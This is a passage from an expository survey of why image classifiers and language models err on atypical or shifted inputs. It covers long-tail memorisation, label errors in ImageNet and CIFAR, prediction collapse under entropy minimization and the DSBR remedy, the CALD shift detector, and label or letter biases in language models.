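Kaplun and colleagues collected non-monotone images into a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. They started from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and kept only the test images that a fine-tuned CLIP model classified correctly, to exclude wrong and ambiguous labels. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and chose the 100 images in each class on which accuracy fell most during training.

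As the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by nearly 20 percentage points. The researchers selected the images because ResNet-18 showed this pattern on them, so that network's result partly reflects the selection. DenseNet-121 showed the same decline, which is better evidence because it wasn't used to select the images.

Weaker networks often classify these images correctly, so networks can learn to do it. Better networks may get them wrong because training replaces a crude feature with one that works better on most images. Suppose a weak network labels anything against a plain blue background an airplane. It correctly labels an airplane photographed against the sky from an odd angle. A better network that relies on wings classifies more images correctly overall, but gets this one wrong because the wings are out of sight. This would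 resemble the experiments with planted features, where one useful feature kept a network from using another. However, the accuracy figures don't show which features changed, or whether the networks make the new errors with high confidence.

Pretraining ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet left far fewer CIFAR-10 test images non-monotone, and most became compatible. This held even among networks with the same overall accuracy. The two pretrained networks also behaved more like each other than like the same architectures without pretraining, so the features a network starts with seem to matter more here than its architecture.

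Pretrained networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with their accuracy on CIFAR-10. CLIP's perfect final score is uninformative because the researchers used CLIP to choose the images. The ImageNet-pretrained networks are a fairer test, although their training data may overlap with the test images, since CINIC-10 takes many of its pictures from the wider ImageNet collection.

### Test images that depend on one training image

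Some atypical photographs have only one close counterpart in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this explains why accurate networks memorise individual examples. Each class is a mixture of many kinds of image, such as cars from the side, cars from the front, and cars half buried in snow. A few kinds are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution its "long tail". The network may be unable to classify a rare kind until it has trained on an example of it.

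Suppose a training set has n = 50,000 images. A thousand kinds of image each make up 1/n of all data, and 100,000 rarer kinds each make up a hundredth of that. On average, about 368 kinds from the first group and 990 from the second will appear exactly once in the training set. Learning the label of an image from the first group helps with 1/n of future images, while learning one from the second helps with a hundredth as many. About 27% of the images that are the only example of their kind therefore provide 97% of the benefit of learning them all. Nothing in the training set shows which group such an image belongs to, so a network can get the benefit only by memorising all of them.

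Feldman's theorem states the cost of not doing so. Each example that appears once and that the network fails to fit adds at least τ₁ to the expected error rate, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, τ₁ is 0.28/n. Feldman also considers 50,000 kinds whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner.

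The same argument applies to some wrong labels. The network has no similar images from which to infer the right label if an image is the only one of its kind. But if many similar images are labeled correctly, the network can infer the right answer from them, and fitting the wrong label may do harm.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this account on real photographs. They defined the influence of training image i on test image j as

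influence(i, j) = P(correct on j | trained with i) − P(correct on j | trained without i)

Memorisation is the effect that training on an image has on the network's prediction for that same image. Measuring it by retraining a network without each image would take millions of runs, so the researchers trained thousands of networks on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data. For any training image, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't.

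They looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct prediction on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15:

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with such an influence | 888 (8.9%) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
| Of these, influenced by only one training image | 774 | 1,298 |

Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so they reflect how people collected the data more than rare kinds of object. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller, and most of those image pairs looked very similar without coming from the same series.

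To check the estimates, Feldman and Zhang removed the influential images, at most 2% of the training set, from CIFAR-100 and retrained. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 influenced test images, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. That drop accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, so the removed images had helped with almost no other test images.

This qualifies the multi-view theory, in which a network memorises a training image by its accidental details and becomes no more accurate on new photographs. Some memorised images clearly help the network classify new photographs. But of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images that the networks memorised to a similar degree, at most 1,015 strongly influenced any test image. The theory may still describe many of the others, although a larger test set would contain images similar to more of them.

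*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports training a vision transformer on ImageNet-LT with a strong penalty against memorisation. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes rose in some cases but not others. This fits the long-tail account, but a penalty that strong might also hinder other kinds of learning that small classes need. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the account to new combinations of rare features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how closely some of the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets.

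### When the test label is wrong

Some true-class probabilities near zero occur because the label is wrong and the prediction is correct, as with the clear side view of a car labeled "cat". In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. Their method estimates how many labels are wrong and flags that number of examples, starting with those where the label's probability is furthest below that of another class. Five people then looked at each flagged image, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

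| Test set | Images flagged | Label errors | Errors among flagged images | Errors in the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |

The method flags the images on which the network's prediction most strongly contradicts the label, but human reviewers upheld the label for 80% of the flagged images on CIFAR-10 and 46% on ImageNet. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, a majority of reviewers chose the class the method proposed in only 1,428 cases. In another 597, a majority saw both classes. The rest had no majority answer or showed neither class.

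Some of the wrongly flagged images were atypical members of their class. One was labeled "airplane" and showed the view from the cockpit, with the runway ahead and only part of the plane's nose visible. Another showed a small part of an old sewing machine.

On CIFAR-10, wrong labels explain few of the errors. The ResNet-50 that Mukhoti and colleagues trained with cross-entropy misclassified 495 of the 10,000 test images, and the audit found only 54 label errors in the whole test set. The audit may have missed some, since nobody checked the images its method didn't flag.

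Wrong labels can make a network look better as well as worse. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the original labels of the mislabeled images more often than smaller networks did, but the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had apparently learned systematic mistakes that the training and test labels share. A network can therefore be wrong even when it gives the recorded label a high probability.

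### Errors that remain in recent models

In the newest audit of ImageNet's labels, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to check all 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as the test set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, roughly twice the share found earlier. That 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. A third of the images show objects from several classes.

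The researchers tested ten models against the new labels, leaving out images without a valid class and accepting any of an image's correct labels. Their accuracy figures make it possible to work out where the errors fall:

| Model | Error rate where the old label was right | Error rate where the old label was wrong | Share of all errors where the old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 3.2% | 66% | 66% |
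| SigLIP2-g | 6.4% | 60% | 47% |
| DINOv3 | 7.2% | 66% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 56% | 22% |

EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, was the most accurate of the ten. Two thirds of its remaining errors were on images that the original annotators also mislabeled. Many of these images are hard, such as photos of two snake species that look almost identical to a non-expert. EVA-02 may also have learned some of the annotators' mistakes from its training labels. It still made about 1,400 errors on images whose original label was correct, so correcting the labels doesn't remove the problem.

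Most of GPT-5.4's errors are on images whose original label was right. Because GPT-5.4 is a general model that answers in words, some of these errors may be failures to match an answer to a class name rather than failures to recognise an object. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on one set of images ranged from 53% to 71%, depending on how they posed the question and matched the answer to a class.

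Toys, drawings and other imitations of an object remained harder for all ten models. On images with a single correct label, accuracy on such depictions was 2 percentage points lower than average for GPT-5.4, 4 for EVA-02 and 7 for DINOv3. Pretraining on large collections has therefore made this kind of atypical image less difficult, but still harder than average. Accuracy is calculated from predicted labels, so it doesn't measure how much probability the correct class received.

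The new labels aren't final either. The annotators weren't experts on animals and could see models' suggestions as they worked, which may have influenced them. Kisel and colleagues asked the annotators to recheck a set of difficult cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and the annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer about half the time.

Test sets of unusual images also contain label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 2,861 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch have wrong labels, as do at least 433 of the 7,500 in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. They counted the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed on a class other than the label, then reduced that count by the rate at which such agreement was wrong on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The true number for ImageNet-Sketch could be lower if the two models share more mistakes on sketches than on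 photographs.

### Which feature was missing

None of these measurements identifies the feature whose absence caused a particular error. Suppose a network misclassifies the front-facing car, the car has an improbable representation, and weaker networks classify it correctly. The missing wheels could explain all of this, but the photograph may also differ from most training images in its camera height, lighting and the garage wall behind the car, any of which could have changed the prediction.

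Cropping a photograph only slightly narrows the possible explanations for a model's errors. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each image to its largest object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. The model may have relied on the surroundings, but cropping also changes the object's apparent size and leaves fewer labels that count as correct. To test whether the wheels matter, a researcher would have to add them to the front view, or hide them in side views, while keeping everything else the same.

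## Counts of predicted classes after a model is moved

Counts of predicted classes show whether a network's errors on unusual photographs go to one class or to many, which accuracy doesn't show. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) compared such counts with the true class frequencies for networks trained on images from one source and tested on images from another. Their counts are the most direct evidence that a network can assign inputs from other classes to a single class.

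### A tumor classifier in another hospital

One of these networks, a ResNet-50, classifies microscope images of small patches of breast tissue as normal or tumor. The patches come from five hospitals with different stains, scanners and laboratory procedures. Nielen and colleagues trained the network on patches from hospital 2 and tested it on patches from the others. They also took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested it on photographs with added noise or fog. The last column of the table shows the predictions after entropy minimization, a method that continues training the network on unlabeled images from the new source.

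| Test data | Class | True share | Predicted share | Predicted share after entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| | Tumor | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| | Tumor | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, moderate Gaussian noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| | Median of the other 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
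| ImageNet, strongest fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| | Median of the other 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In hospital 5, the network called 85.0% of patches normal when only 49.6% were, so it must have missed at least 70% of the tumor patches. In hospital 4, the prediction bias was 13 percentage points, which means that at least 13% of the predictions were wrong. The paper also lists an accuracy of 92% for that hospital, which can't come from the same run.

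Accuracy also depends on the direction of the move. The network trained in hospital 2 was 64% accurate in hospital 5, while one trained in hospital 5 was 90% accurate in hospital 2.

In the fog test, the network labeled about 2,550 of roughly 10,000 photographs as geysers, although only about 20 showed one. Geyser thus received about a quarter of the predictions, and it became a dominant class only after entropy minimization. Under moderate noise, no class received more than 0.3% of the predictions, even after adaptation.

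The hospital skew doesn't match the training frequencies. Each hospital's patches are about half normal and half tumor, so the optimal constant solution would give each class a probability of about 0.5.

### Shares of predictions and probabilities

As in the earlier example of 100 images, these counts don't show how confident the predictions were. The network could have given each patch it called normal in hospital 5 a probability of 0.99 for that class, or only 0.51 if its outputs had stayed close to the balanced training frequencies with a slight bias toward normal.

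Across all 20 pairs of hospitals, the paper's ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 87.4% and an average calibration error of 8.4 points, so its average confidence was between 79% and 96%. Most predictions were therefore not near-ties. But these averages include many moves that did little harm, and the outputs in hospital 5 may have been quite different.

### Clusters that drift across a fixed boundary

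Nielen and colleagues attribute the skew to how the network represents images. After training, the representations of each class form a cluster, and the final layer sets a boundary between the clusters. A new scanner or stain changes the representations but not the boundary. One cluster may then move across the boundary or partly merge with its neighbor, so the network predicts the neighbor's class more often.

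Suppose each patch has a single score, around −2 for normal tissue and +2 for tumors, with the boundary at 0. A new stain that lowers every score by 2.5 would move the tumor patches to around −0.5. The network would classify most of them as normal, even though the two clusters would be as far apart as before. If the stain instead lowered only the tumor scores, to around −2, the clusters would overlap and no boundary could separate them.

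The paper's averages suggest that in many new hospitals the network could still tell tumors from normal tissue, but its scores had drifted, leaving the fixed boundary in the wrong place. Before adaptation, a randomly chosen tumor patch had a higher tumor score than a randomly chosen normal patch 97% of the time, averaged over the hospital pairs, but accuracy at the fixed boundary averaged only 87.4%.

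Some of the evidence for merging comes from two-dimensional plots of the representations. Athreya and Rosen (2025) warn in *HOLE* that the clusters in such plots can be artifacts of the method used to flatten the data. The counts of predicted classes don't have this problem, but they don't establish the mechanism either.

Nielen and colleagues conjecture that the geyser predictions occur because fog makes photographs of many subjects look like photographs of geysers. If so, these are look-alike errors with a shared cause. Retraining the network without the geyser class could test this by showing whether it then assigns foggy images to other classes that involve steam or mist.

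### How entropy minimization turns a skew into collapse

Entropy minimization adapts a network to new data without labels. Its best-known version, Tent, takes a batch of test images and computes the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ of the network's output for each. It then changes the network slightly to lower the average entropy and moves on to the next batch. Tent adjusts only the scale and shift settings of the network's normalization layers, so the final boundary stays fixed while the representations move. The method relies on confident predictions being correct more often than uncertain ones, but the loss doesn't depend on whether any prediction is correct.

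With two classes, let z be the logit for normal minus the logit for tumor, and p the probability of normal. Then

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore raises z for patches where it is positive and lowers it for patches where it is negative. But all patches share the same adjustable settings, so the larger group can push the smaller group's z in the same direction as its own.

Suppose adaptation can change only a single offset added to every z. If 85 patches have z = 1 and 15 have z = −1, each patch pushes the offset toward its own class with a strength of 0.197. The net push is 70 × 0.197 = 13.8 toward normal. Once the offset exceeds 1, the network classifies all 100 patches as normal, and further steps increase its confidence.

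A skew doesn't always lead to collapse, even in this simple model. If the values of z were 4 and −4, the offset would again start to grow. But as the tumor patches approached the boundary, they would push back harder, while the normal patches would push less. The offset would settle at about 1.25, and the 15 tumor patches would keep their label.

In hospital 4, entropy minimization corrected most of the skew. Similar patches receive similar adjustments, so if a cluster still matches a class, patches near the boundary can move with the rest of their cluster to the correct side. In hospital 5, more than half of the tumor patches had already moved into the normal cluster. Tightening that cluster pulled in the others, and the counts became more skewed with each update.

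An earlier explanation was that a few images cause collapse by producing unusually large updates. To test this, Nielen and colleagues ranked images by the size of the update each would cause at the start, then adapted networks on separate slices of the ranking. The results were about the same for every slice, both where adaptation succeeded and where it failed. Large updates may therefore be a symptom of collapse rather than its cause.

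The collapsed output differs from the optimal constant solution for cross-entropy. Any output that gives one class a probability of 1 has zero entropy, however rare that class was in training. The loss also makes high confidence likely after a collapse, but one class receiving 100% of the predictions doesn't prove that confidence is high.

### Equal weight for each predicted class

The remedy proposed by Nielen and colleagues, called Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), gives each predicted class the same total weight in the entropy loss:

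L = (1/B) Σₓ H(x) / (K · P(ŷ(x)))

Here B is the number of images in the batch, K is the number of classes, ŷ(x) is the class predicted for image x, and P(k) is the estimated share of predictions that go to class k. If 85% of patches are predicted to be normal, each of them has a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and each patch predicted to be a tumor has a weight of 3.33. In the example with z = 1 and z = −1, the two pushes on the offset would cancel.

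A batch of 64 images can't represent 1,000 classes, so the method keeps a running estimate of P. By default, the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the share in the current batch.

| Network and test data | No adaptation | Tent | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, tissue patches | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with strong corruptions | 31.4% | 32.2% | 48.8% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet with strong corruptions | 39.8% | 51.9% | 64.4% |
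| Vision transformer, the same with one class dominating each batch | 39.8% | 53.0% | 42.2% |

Tent's average accuracy on the tissue patches does not show that, on a substantial share of the hospital pairs, its accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level. DSBR had no such collapse. In the fog test, the initial skew disappeared by about the 400th batch. On brain scans, where the original networks were already weak, the transformer's accuracy fell from 37.2% to 36.5% with DSBR.

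Equal weights are a mistake when most images in each batch really do belong to one class, as in the last row of the table. There, DSBR treated the skewed count as bias and did much worse than Tent. A slower running estimate, which keeps 0.99 of its old value at each step, raised the accuracy to 56.2% because it draws on many more batches.

A slower estimate wouldn't help if the class frequencies had changed permanently. Suppose that 98% of the patches at a screening clinic are normal and the network predicts exactly that share. Each patch classified as a tumor would then have 49 times the weight of one classified as normal, so a few false alarms could strongly influence the adaptation. Even so, when Nielen and colleagues made the ImageNet classes very unequal in size, DSBR raised the transformer's average accuracy per class by 14 points over no adaptation. A hospital can't tell from the predicted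 shares alone whether its classifier is biased or its population has changed, so it would need labels for some of its own patches.

### Corruptions that pull many classes toward one label

Fog is not the only corruption that favors a class. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, built a collection of data sets with realistic wrong labels by corrupting inputs and having several trained models label them. For CIFAR-10, they used four image models, including CLIP, and took each image's label from one of the four at random. Under strong corruption, many true classes often received the same label, which the paper calls an attractor class:

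| Corruption | Attractor | Increase in its share of labels | Share of its labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Gaussian noise | Frog | 22 points | 24% |
| Strongest loss of contrast | Cat | 19 points | 26% |
| Strongest pixelation | Truck | 20 points | 27% |
| Moderate glass blur | Frog | 30 points | 20% |

CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, but under glass blur the models labeled about 40% of all images "frog", and only a fifth of those images showed frogs. The class predicted too often depends on both the corruption and the data set. Changes in brightness had little effect on the balance of predicted labels on CIFAR-10 but made models label more handwritten digits "8", while rotation made them label more digits "2".

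Some of these shifts have a visible cause. Islam and colleagues show a handwritten 5 whose gaps fill with scattered bright pixels until it resembles an 8. If the same corruption closes the gaps in many digits, the model misclassifies digits from different classes as the one class they all resemble.

Most of the errors come from the corruption rather than from images that were already ambiguous. When the researchers kept only images that all four models had classified correctly before corruption, the share of wrong labels under glass blur fell only from 65% to 62%. The labels are pooled across models, so a 40% share for "frog" could mean that each model gives that answer about 40% of the time, or that one model gives it almost every time and the others much less often.

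A similar test on Adult, a table of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, skewed predictions differently. Deleting entries often shifted predictions toward the majority class, the lower earners, while multiplying numerical entries by 10 to 1,000 could shift them toward the higher earners. When entries are missing, the class frequencies in the training data may have more influence, as in the 95-to-5 example of cars and cats. A greatly inflated number may look like a sign of high income. Two of the five models in this pool are built from decision trees, so the pattern may not be specific to neural networks.

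Errors that concentrate on one class also make wrong labels harder to detect. Co-Teaching is a training method that discards high-loss examples because they are probably mislabeled. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66% when weak classifiers supplied the labels and 48% were wrong, but only 45% when the labels were produced under Gaussian noise and 49% were wrong. The accuracy of ordinary training fell only from 63% to 61%. Islam and colleagues explain that the network easily learns a consistent pattern of wrong labels, so those labels no longer have a high loss.

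### Clusters that shatter

Athreya and Rosen found that a vision transformer's classes can split up instead of merging when its input images are corrupted. They fine-tuned the transformer on CIFAR-10 and took its last-layer representations of 200 test images, 20 from each class. They linked images whose representations were closer than a chosen threshold and treated each linked group as a cluster. A cluster with images from more than one class would be a sign of merging.

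| Test images | Accuracy | Clusters | Images whose class is the majority in their cluster | Average share of a class in its largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 96% | 87% |
| Strongest fog | 75.8% | 94 | 92% | 53% |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 68.3% | 128 | 95% | 37% |

Under noise, the number of clusters nearly quadrupled, and on average little more than a third of a class's images stayed in the same cluster. Athreya and Rosen conclude that the classes break into small, mostly pure clusters.

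The fragmentation is clear, but the high purity is weaker evidence against merging. An image alone in its cluster always counts as pure, and if 200 images form 128 clusters, at least 56 must be alone. Athreya and Rosen prove that purity reaches its maximum when every image is in its own cluster, which is why they report both measures.

The pattern also depends on the type of noise. When salt-and-pepper noise turned 10% of pixels black or white, most classes in the same transformer merged into a single cluster at a lower threshold than on clean images.

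Clusters of representations don't show how many predictions each class receives, because fragments of several classes could all lie on the same side of a boundary, and a boundary could cut through a merged cluster. But with ten equally common classes and an accuracy of 68.3%, no class can receive more than 41.7% of the predictions. Gaussian noise therefore didn't give this transformer a dominant class, although the transformer could still have favored frogs as much as the pool of models did.

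A ResNet-50 in the same paper fell to exactly 10.0% accuracy under both salt-and-pepper noise and Poisson noise, which imitates the graininess of low-light photographs. A network that gave every image the same label would also score 10%, because the images are split evenly among ten classes. Other patterns of error could produce the same score, so only a count of the predictions could confirm that the network chose one class every time.

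The type of network can't fully explain why some studies find merging and others shattering, because Tent caused vision transformers to collapse on some hospital pairs too. The list of classes may also matter, since CIFAR-10 has no geyser class for foggy photographs to resemble.

### An alarm for models of tabular data

A hospital or bank usually has no labels for new cases, so it can't measure prediction bias directly. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a monitor that tries to detect harmful shifts without those labels. CALD works with prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. A user gives the network a labeled table, and it predicts labels for new rows without further training.

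In the theory behind CALD, a simplified network represents a new row as a weighted average over the labeled rows, with more weight on similar ones. In the limit where the new row resembles none of them, the weights become nearly equal, so all such rows get almost the same representation. The final layer would then give them almost the same output, and the network would predict the same class for all of them. The limit doesn't specify which class or how probable it would be. If the average mostly reflected the label frequencies, the predicted class might be only modestly more probable than the others.

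Nguyen and colleagues use this limit as motivation, because it assumes a network with a single attention layer and data that have no overlap with the labeled table. Their main theorem needs only a weaker assumption, that the representations of unusual and familiar rows are nearly at right angles, but its condition for guaranteed detection held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. CALD's results on real data therefore aren't evidence that unusual rows converge on one class.

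To test a new batch, CALD briefly retrains the final part of the network on two goals at once. The network must keep classifying a set of familiar, labeled rows correctly, and it must also disagree with its own original predictions on the new batch. If the new rows are familiar, these goals conflict, and the loss on the labeled rows stays high. If the new rows are unusual enough, the goals hardly interfere. For a small step of size η, the change in the loss on the labeled rows is approximately

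−η(‖gₐ‖² + gₐ·gₑ)

Here gₐ is the gradient for the labeled rows and gₑ is the gradient for disagreement. If ‖gₐ‖² is 1 and gₐ·gₑ is −0.8, the loss falls by 0.2η. If gₐ·gₑ is 0 instead, the loss falls by η. CALD raises an alarm when the final loss is lower than in almost all trial runs on familiar data.

The researchers tested it on 14 data sets and called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. Averaging their results over the seven harmful and seven benign shifts gives:

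| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| Largest softmax probability | 95% | 45% |

With TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of the seven harmful data sets and 71% on the other, which held heart disease records. A much simpler detector based on the largest softmax probability detected harm about as well, so CALD's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. It still raised them on at least 92% of the benign batches of bank marketing and diabetes records, with either network. CALD's learning rate was also chosen using data known to have shifted, which a user wouldn't have, though a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection.

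On one harmful shift, involving tissue patches from the same collection that Nielen and colleagues used, CALD raised an alarm on every batch with TabICL but on only 19% of batches with TabPFN. An alarm doesn't show which class gained predictions. CALD can also miss some kinds of change, and Nguyen and colleagues say it can't be expected to detect pure label shift or concept shift.

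## Default answers in language models

A language model can also classify inputs from labeled examples without further training. The user writes the examples into the prompt, followed by an unlabeled item. The model's answer is the label word with the highest probability of coming next. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that this method was very unstable in GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. The accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 ranged from 54%, close to chance, to 93%, depending on the order of the same four labeled film reviews.

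"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) attributes the instability of GPT-3's few-shot accuracy to three biases. Majority-label bias favors the label that appears most often among the prompt's examples. Recency bias favors labels near the end of the prompt and can outweigh majority-label bias. For example, when the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Common-token bias favors words that are frequent in the pretraining text. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

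### Measuring the default with an empty input

To measure these biases together, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give both labels a probability of 0.5, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave Positive 0.618. Their correction, called contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input. Suppose a mildly critical review gets 0.58 for Positive:

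| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Output on "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Output on the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Review divided by "N/A" | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The prediction changes from Positive to Negative. The correction amounts to subtracting 0.48 from Positive's logit lead over Negative on every review. It resembles the correction for label frequencies in the retinal scan experiment, but here a researcher has no labeled training set in which to count the classes, and so takes the offset from the model's own output.

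With four examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 61% to 86% on news topics, but only from 93.6% to 94.3% on film reviews. The gain also depends on the content-free input. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69% with "the" as the content-free input, and 79% with "the man". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method assumes a model should give every label the same probability on an empty input. That assumption is wrong if some classes are more common than others.

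### Label bias in newer models

GPT-3 is long out of date, but much newer open models can have stronger biases than the one in this example. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, write text from left to right. The other three are diffusion models, which start from masked words and fill them in over several steps. The researchers kept the examples balanced and changed the label words, for instance by calling positive reviews "kind" and negative ones "cruel". With eight examples in alternating order, the models chose the first word of each pair this often:

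| Label words | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | 91% | 88% |
| kind / cruel | 99% | 100% |
| rich / poor | 99% | 50% |
| strong / weak | 59% | 48% |

The test items were split evenly between the two classes, but Llama-3 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 13 of the 18 pairs with usable output, and Qwen3.5 did so on 7 of 20. In about 85% of such cases across all five models, the dominant answer also had high confidence. The average gap between the two words' logits exceeded 3, which gives the favored word over 95% of the probability the two words share.

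With the ordinary labels "positive" and "negative", Llama-3 classified only about 50% of the reviews correctly, which is surprising because the largest GPT-3 classified about 94% of reviews from the same collection correctly. Guo and Yuan used one fixed prompt template, so fewer label pairs might collapse with another.

A collapsed model may still distinguish the inputs internally. Suppose the logit for "positive" leads by 5 on positive reviews and by 3 on negative ones. The model answers "positive" every time, although its scores separate the two kinds of review. Batch calibration subtracts the average lead over a batch of reviews, here 4, which leaves +1 and −1 and makes every answer correct. Contextual calibration subtracts the lead on an empty input instead. If that lead is 2, the results are +3 and +1, and the model still answers "positive" every time.

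This seems to have happened in many of the tests. Of 45 collapsed cases, contextual calibration repaired 16, while batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. Subtracting an average tends to balance any set of scores, so restored accuracy is better evidence than balanced answers that the model had extracted something from the input. In the other nine cases, the balanced answers were still uninformative. Like DSBR, batch calibration can do harm when most items in a batch really belong to one class.

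The model's preference before it had seen any examples matched the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases. Word frequency was a worse predictor, although common-token bias would suggest that the collapse follows it. Where one label word was much more frequent than the other, the model favored the more frequent word in only 7 of 14 cases.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found in *RBCorr* that larger and instruction-tuned models usually have less label bias. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave its more common answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the instruction-tuned version. Contextual calibration raised the base version's accuracy on these questions from 59% to 71%, but lowered its accuracy on four-choice social science questions from 70% to 56%. Subtracting each answer's average log-probability over 100 class-balanced calibration questions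 raised accuracy on the story questions to 88%. These corrections rarely carried over to another model, prompt format or data set.

### Preferred letters in multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test, a model's default answer can be a letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tests for this by asking each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under each letter. A model that relies on the content keeps choosing the same option, while one that always answers A chooses a different option each time. With this design, how unevenly the model picks letters across all answers equals the share of questions on which its chosen option changes, multiplied by how unevenly it picks letters on those questions.

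Across 41 open models, the chosen option changed mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, and the answers then leaned toward the letters each model generally favored. A letter preference therefore has the most influence when the evidence for any option is weak. The preference was extreme in three models that scored no better than chance on *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France. Claire-7B mostly answered D, CroissantLLM Chat mostly answered C, and Luciole-1B mostly answered B.

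Ok and colleagues detected no letter preference in three recent OpenAI models. One of them, gpt-6-luna, changed its chosen option on 34% of 535 questions, which left many uncertain cases where a letter preference could have appeared. On those questions, each letter's share was typically within about one percentage point of 25%. Much of the change was random, since gpt-6-luna also gave a different answer 17% of the time when given exactly the same prompt again. gpt-6.1-sol changed its chosen option on 4% of questions and gpt-5.6-terra on 12%.

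### Defaults learned from unfamiliar training examples

Most of these experiments didn't vary how familiar the questions were. Kang, Wallace and colleagues did in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), using Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a specific task) and tested whether it would respond to unfamiliar questions with the answers it had been taught to give for material it didn't know. Katie Kang also led the study in which image classifiers' outputs approached a constant.

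They measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the model answered it before fine-tuning. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, they used the loss on the correct letter. Unlike the measures of atypicality for images, this score depends on the answer as well as the input, so a question about an obscure person can count as very unfamiliar even if its wording is ordinary.

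Fine-tuning can teach correct answers to familiar questions by building on associations the model already has. For unfamiliar ones, the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn a single "blind guess":

P_unf = arg min_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

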